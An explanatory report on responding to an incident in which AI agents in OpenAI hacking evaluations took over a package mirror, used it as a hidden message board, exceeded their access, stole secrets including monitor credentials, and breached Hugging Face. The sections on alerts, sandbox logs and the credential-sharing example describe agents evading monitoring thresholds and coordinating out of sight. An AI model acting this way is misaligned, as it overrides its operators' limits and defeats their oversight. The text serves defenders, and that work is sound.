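Storage costs limit how much data an operator can keep. If each of DeepSeek's 3 million daily sandboxes ran 70 commands, and each command took up 1 KB in the log, the logs would grow by 210 GB a day. Saving 100 MB of disk data from every sandbox would add 300 TB a day. An operator can therefore afford to log every sandbox but has to choose which disks to save. The logs need protection because commands often contain passwords or customer data.

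### Three ordinary logs

Suppose runs 1, 2 and 3 are training tasks that should be independent of one another. The control plane gives a download credential, K, to run 1 only. A monitoring tool raises an alert if a sandbox downloads more than 50 MB.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Control plane | Run 1 gets address A and credential K; run 2 gets address B; run 3 gets address C |
| 10:05 | Package mirror | Address A creates a folder |
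| 10:06 | Package mirror | Addresses B and C list the folder |
| 10:08 | Outbound proxy | Address B downloads 40 MB with credential K |
| 10:08 | Outbound proxy | Address C downloads 40 MB with credential K |
| 10:18 | Control plane | Run 1's sandbox ends; address A goes to run 4 |

The control plane's log shows sandboxes starting and stopping normally. Three addresses use a folder on the mirror, as they might when installing packages. The proxy's log records two downloads below the limit, both with a valid credential.

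The joined logs show that runs 2 and 3 used run 1's credential two minutes after reading a folder that run 1 had created. Together they downloaded 80 MB, which would have triggered the alert if one sandbox had done it. Run 1 almost certainly passed on its credential through the mirror. Without the 10:18 entry, an investigator who looked up address A at noon would have blamed run 4.

A shared folder would be weak evidence by itself, because any two sandboxes that install the same popular package share one, usually for innocent reasons. A rarely used folder followed by two uses of another run's credential is much harder to explain innocently.

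### OpenAI's three alerts

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's responders to port sweeping, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can contact. According to OpenAI, the responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and discovered that agents were using the package mirror as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

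The second alert came on 5 July, after the mirror failed. This time, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. They concluded that agents had gained administrator-level control of the mirror, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But OpenAI's incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The hacking tests resumed two days later.

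On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, the monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to identity systems from accounts associated with the mirror. At first, responders had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face, which had announced its intrusion three days earlier. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included the monitoring tool's own sensor credentials. An intruder might be able to use such credentials to interfere with later alerts.

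The first alert was probably easy to dismiss because port sweeping is normal in a hacking exercise. OpenAI responded to the second alert mainly by repairing the flaws it had found in the mirror, but the next tests gave agents the same kind of impossible tasks and a mirror where they could still leave messages.

Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and other agents reach the internet without permission, but the responders in June did not know this. If they had, they might have treated the port sweep as part of a pattern. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its timeline lists no internal alert between 8 and 13 July, when the agents were preparing and carrying out the attack on Hugging Face.

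### How Hugging Face found the attack

Hugging Face couldn't see the agents' instructions or OpenAI's records. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security signals, detected the intrusion by linking several signals. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* argues that linking them was the most transferable part of the response, because the anomalies were noise on their own.

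However, according to ZenML, the system rated the combined signals as less critical than they were and didn't page the on-call staff. Both companies therefore misjudged evidence of an attack, OpenAI through its staff and Hugging Face through its software. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The last action in the recovered log came about 46 hours after the agents' first known command on a Hugging Face server. According to CyberScoop, detection worked but came too late, because the agents had already taken private data and keys.

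The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists parallel execution and repeated actions among the signs of an AI-driven attack. These signs are useful to a company that doesn't normally see such traffic, but less useful on a swarm platform, where thousands of agents behave this way while doing what their operators want.

Fake credentials, which no legitimate task uses, work better there. A single attempt to use one is strong evidence of trouble, even if the agent has otherwise been quiet. If a tenth of the credentials an agent could find were fake, an agent that tried 14 at random would have a 77% chance of using at least one fake. SANS recommends placing such traps widely, and OpenAI is adding this kind of tripwire to its research systems. These traps may catch fewer deliberate attackers, who could try fewer credentials or learn to recognise the fakes. SANS warns that the July agents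 were loud because nobody had told them to be stealthy.

### When the models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack using leading commercial models. This required sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

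GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It also helped decipher most of the commands and data that the agents had encrypted, according to the company's timeline as quoted by Schneier. Running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs on Hugging Face's own systems. SANS estimates a more modest time saving, with the work taking about one day instead of three or four.

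Hugging Face advises having a capable local model ready before an incident, though it doesn't regard the refusals as an argument against safety filters. SANS Internet Storm Center also recommends testing the chosen model on real malicious material beforehand, because a model that handles ordinary security questions well may still refuse to analyze such material.

SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because, even with faster analysis, responders couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Rebuilding let the company restore those systems without first working out what every suspicious file did.

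### Stopping a swarm

Deleting the sandboxes may not stop a swarm, because the training system may treat each deleted sandbox as a failure and request another. Responders first have to make the control plane reject the affected job's requests for new sandboxes, then delete the existing ones. DeepSeek's platform can create 5,000 sandboxes a second, so a one-minute delay could allow up to 300,000 more.

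They also have to cut off outbound network traffic, preferably with one rule that covers the whole group. Stopping sandboxes individually can be slow. At 30 requests a second, the default limit of the Amazon service described in *Sandman*, stopping 380,000 of them would take three and a half hours. The rule has to block access to shared services as well as the internet, or the agents can continue to exchange messages.

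Revoking credentials prevents their use from machines outside the platform, such as the sandbox on Modal. Any credentials that the agents created have to be revoked too. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's mirror to issue anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. On 19 July, they had the key that the mirror used to sign its tokens, so they could have replaced any token that OpenAI cancelled unless it also changed the key. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the models had used for messages.

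Pausing the sandboxes stops the agents' programs but preserves their files and memory for investigation. During an attack, responders should use whichever of these controls they can apply first.

It may be harder to stop every copy of a model. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but it then found another little-used version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. The tool will need accurate records, because it will miss runs that lack the right label.

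### Deleting without losing the evidence

Hugging Face could publish such a detailed timeline because it recovered logs from the Modal sandbox while working to stop the agents. If someone had deleted that sandbox at the first sign of trouble, most of the record would have disappeared.

Preserved files also helped the two companies realise that they were investigating the same attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found the Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's mirror. One shared credential might have been a coincidence, since the agents had found many credentials in public places, but three matches made that very unlikely.

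OpenAI preserved those files and then removed the public copies so that nobody else could find the credentials in them.

Responders can do much the same with a sandbox by cutting its network access, pausing it, saving a snapshot of its disk and memory, and then deleting the original. The memory is important because a program or decryption key may exist nowhere else. For 1,000 sandboxes with 4 GB of memory each, the memory alone could take up 4 TB. An operator might therefore save only the sandboxes that caused alerts and a random sample of the others in case the alerts missed something.

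A snapshot captures only one moment, so responders still need the earlier logs. The snapshot may also contain malware and working passwords. Responders should revoke those passwords and store the snapshot where nobody can start an ordinary sandbox from it by mistake.

Cleaning up a shared service raises the same conflict. The rebuilt mirror no longer held the agents' earlier messages, but OpenAI had preserved the old mirror's storage. Legal demands can also restrict deletion. According to Axios, several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI by the end of August to preserve internal documents.

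### Is 30 minutes fast enough?

OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rule.

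If OpenAI had paused the runs an hour after the 12:03 alert on 19 July, it would have acted in time, because its timeline puts the theft of the 956 secrets 100 minutes later. On 11 July, a response half an hour after the malicious dataset was uploaded might have been too late. Agents uploaded it to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board by 05:04, 29 minutes later.

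CyberScoop objects in general terms that human approval slows defenders, while attackers can speed up by adding computing power. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* adds that the attack's successful path was mixed in with unsuccessful actions, so a person reading the log would have struggled to find it in time.

Automatic shutdown would be faster, but it would also act on false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 10,000 on a platform with 3 million runs a day, it would interrupt 300 harmless runs a day. Deleting them would waste their work. Pausing them automatically and having a person review each one within half an hour would do much less harm, although the reviews could take up to 150 hours of staff time a day. This seems like the best way to use slow human review, because the agent can't do further damage while somebody decides. OpenAI is working on a more limited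 version that would end an evaluation if the staff who are paged don't respond quickly.

OpenAI's rule also prevents staff from letting an evaluation continue when they are unsure about an alert. On 27 June, the on-call staff kept the evaluation running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false.

OpenAI claims its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about future attacks, since OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made the comparison. The plan it published in August sets targets for response times but does not report how quickly staff actually respond.

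### What a sandbox provider can do

OpenAI could inspect its own agents' reasoning and stop their runs. A company that rents out sandboxes usually knows less about how customers use them and has less control over that use.

Modal attributes the July incident to its customer's choices. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that customers can open a sandbox to the public without a login, but that this is never the default. Modal recommends that customers require a login, accept connections only from approved addresses, limit outbound traffic and treat all submitted code as untrusted.

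Checking customers' identities would have helped little in this case. Modal could have identified the customer who deployed the application, but the agents used it without an account of their own. An investigator would have needed the application's connection records to find out who was sending the commands, and those records might have led only to another relay.

A provider can still detect some abuse without reading a customer's files. For example, a benchmark application would not normally need to join another company's private network, as the sandbox on Modal did on 12 July. The provider could notice the new destination or an unusual amount of traffic and warn the customer. But customers run all kinds of code in sandboxes, so blocking everything unusual would also stop legitimate work.

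Looking inside every sandbox would catch more, but it would expose customers' source code, data and passwords to the provider's staff and to any intruder who got into the monitoring system. The provider could instead save a snapshot only after a credible report of an attack, and examine it only with the customer's permission or a legal order.

Providers' promises about deletion affect how much time there is to trace an attack. Mistral deletes its sandboxes when a session ends, and Amazon's AgentCore by default ends a session after 15 idle minutes. Modal's statement mainly covers access controls, which can prevent an attack but don't preserve evidence of one. Short retention protects customers' privacy, but a victim who takes a day to trace an attack may contact the provider after the sandbox is gone.
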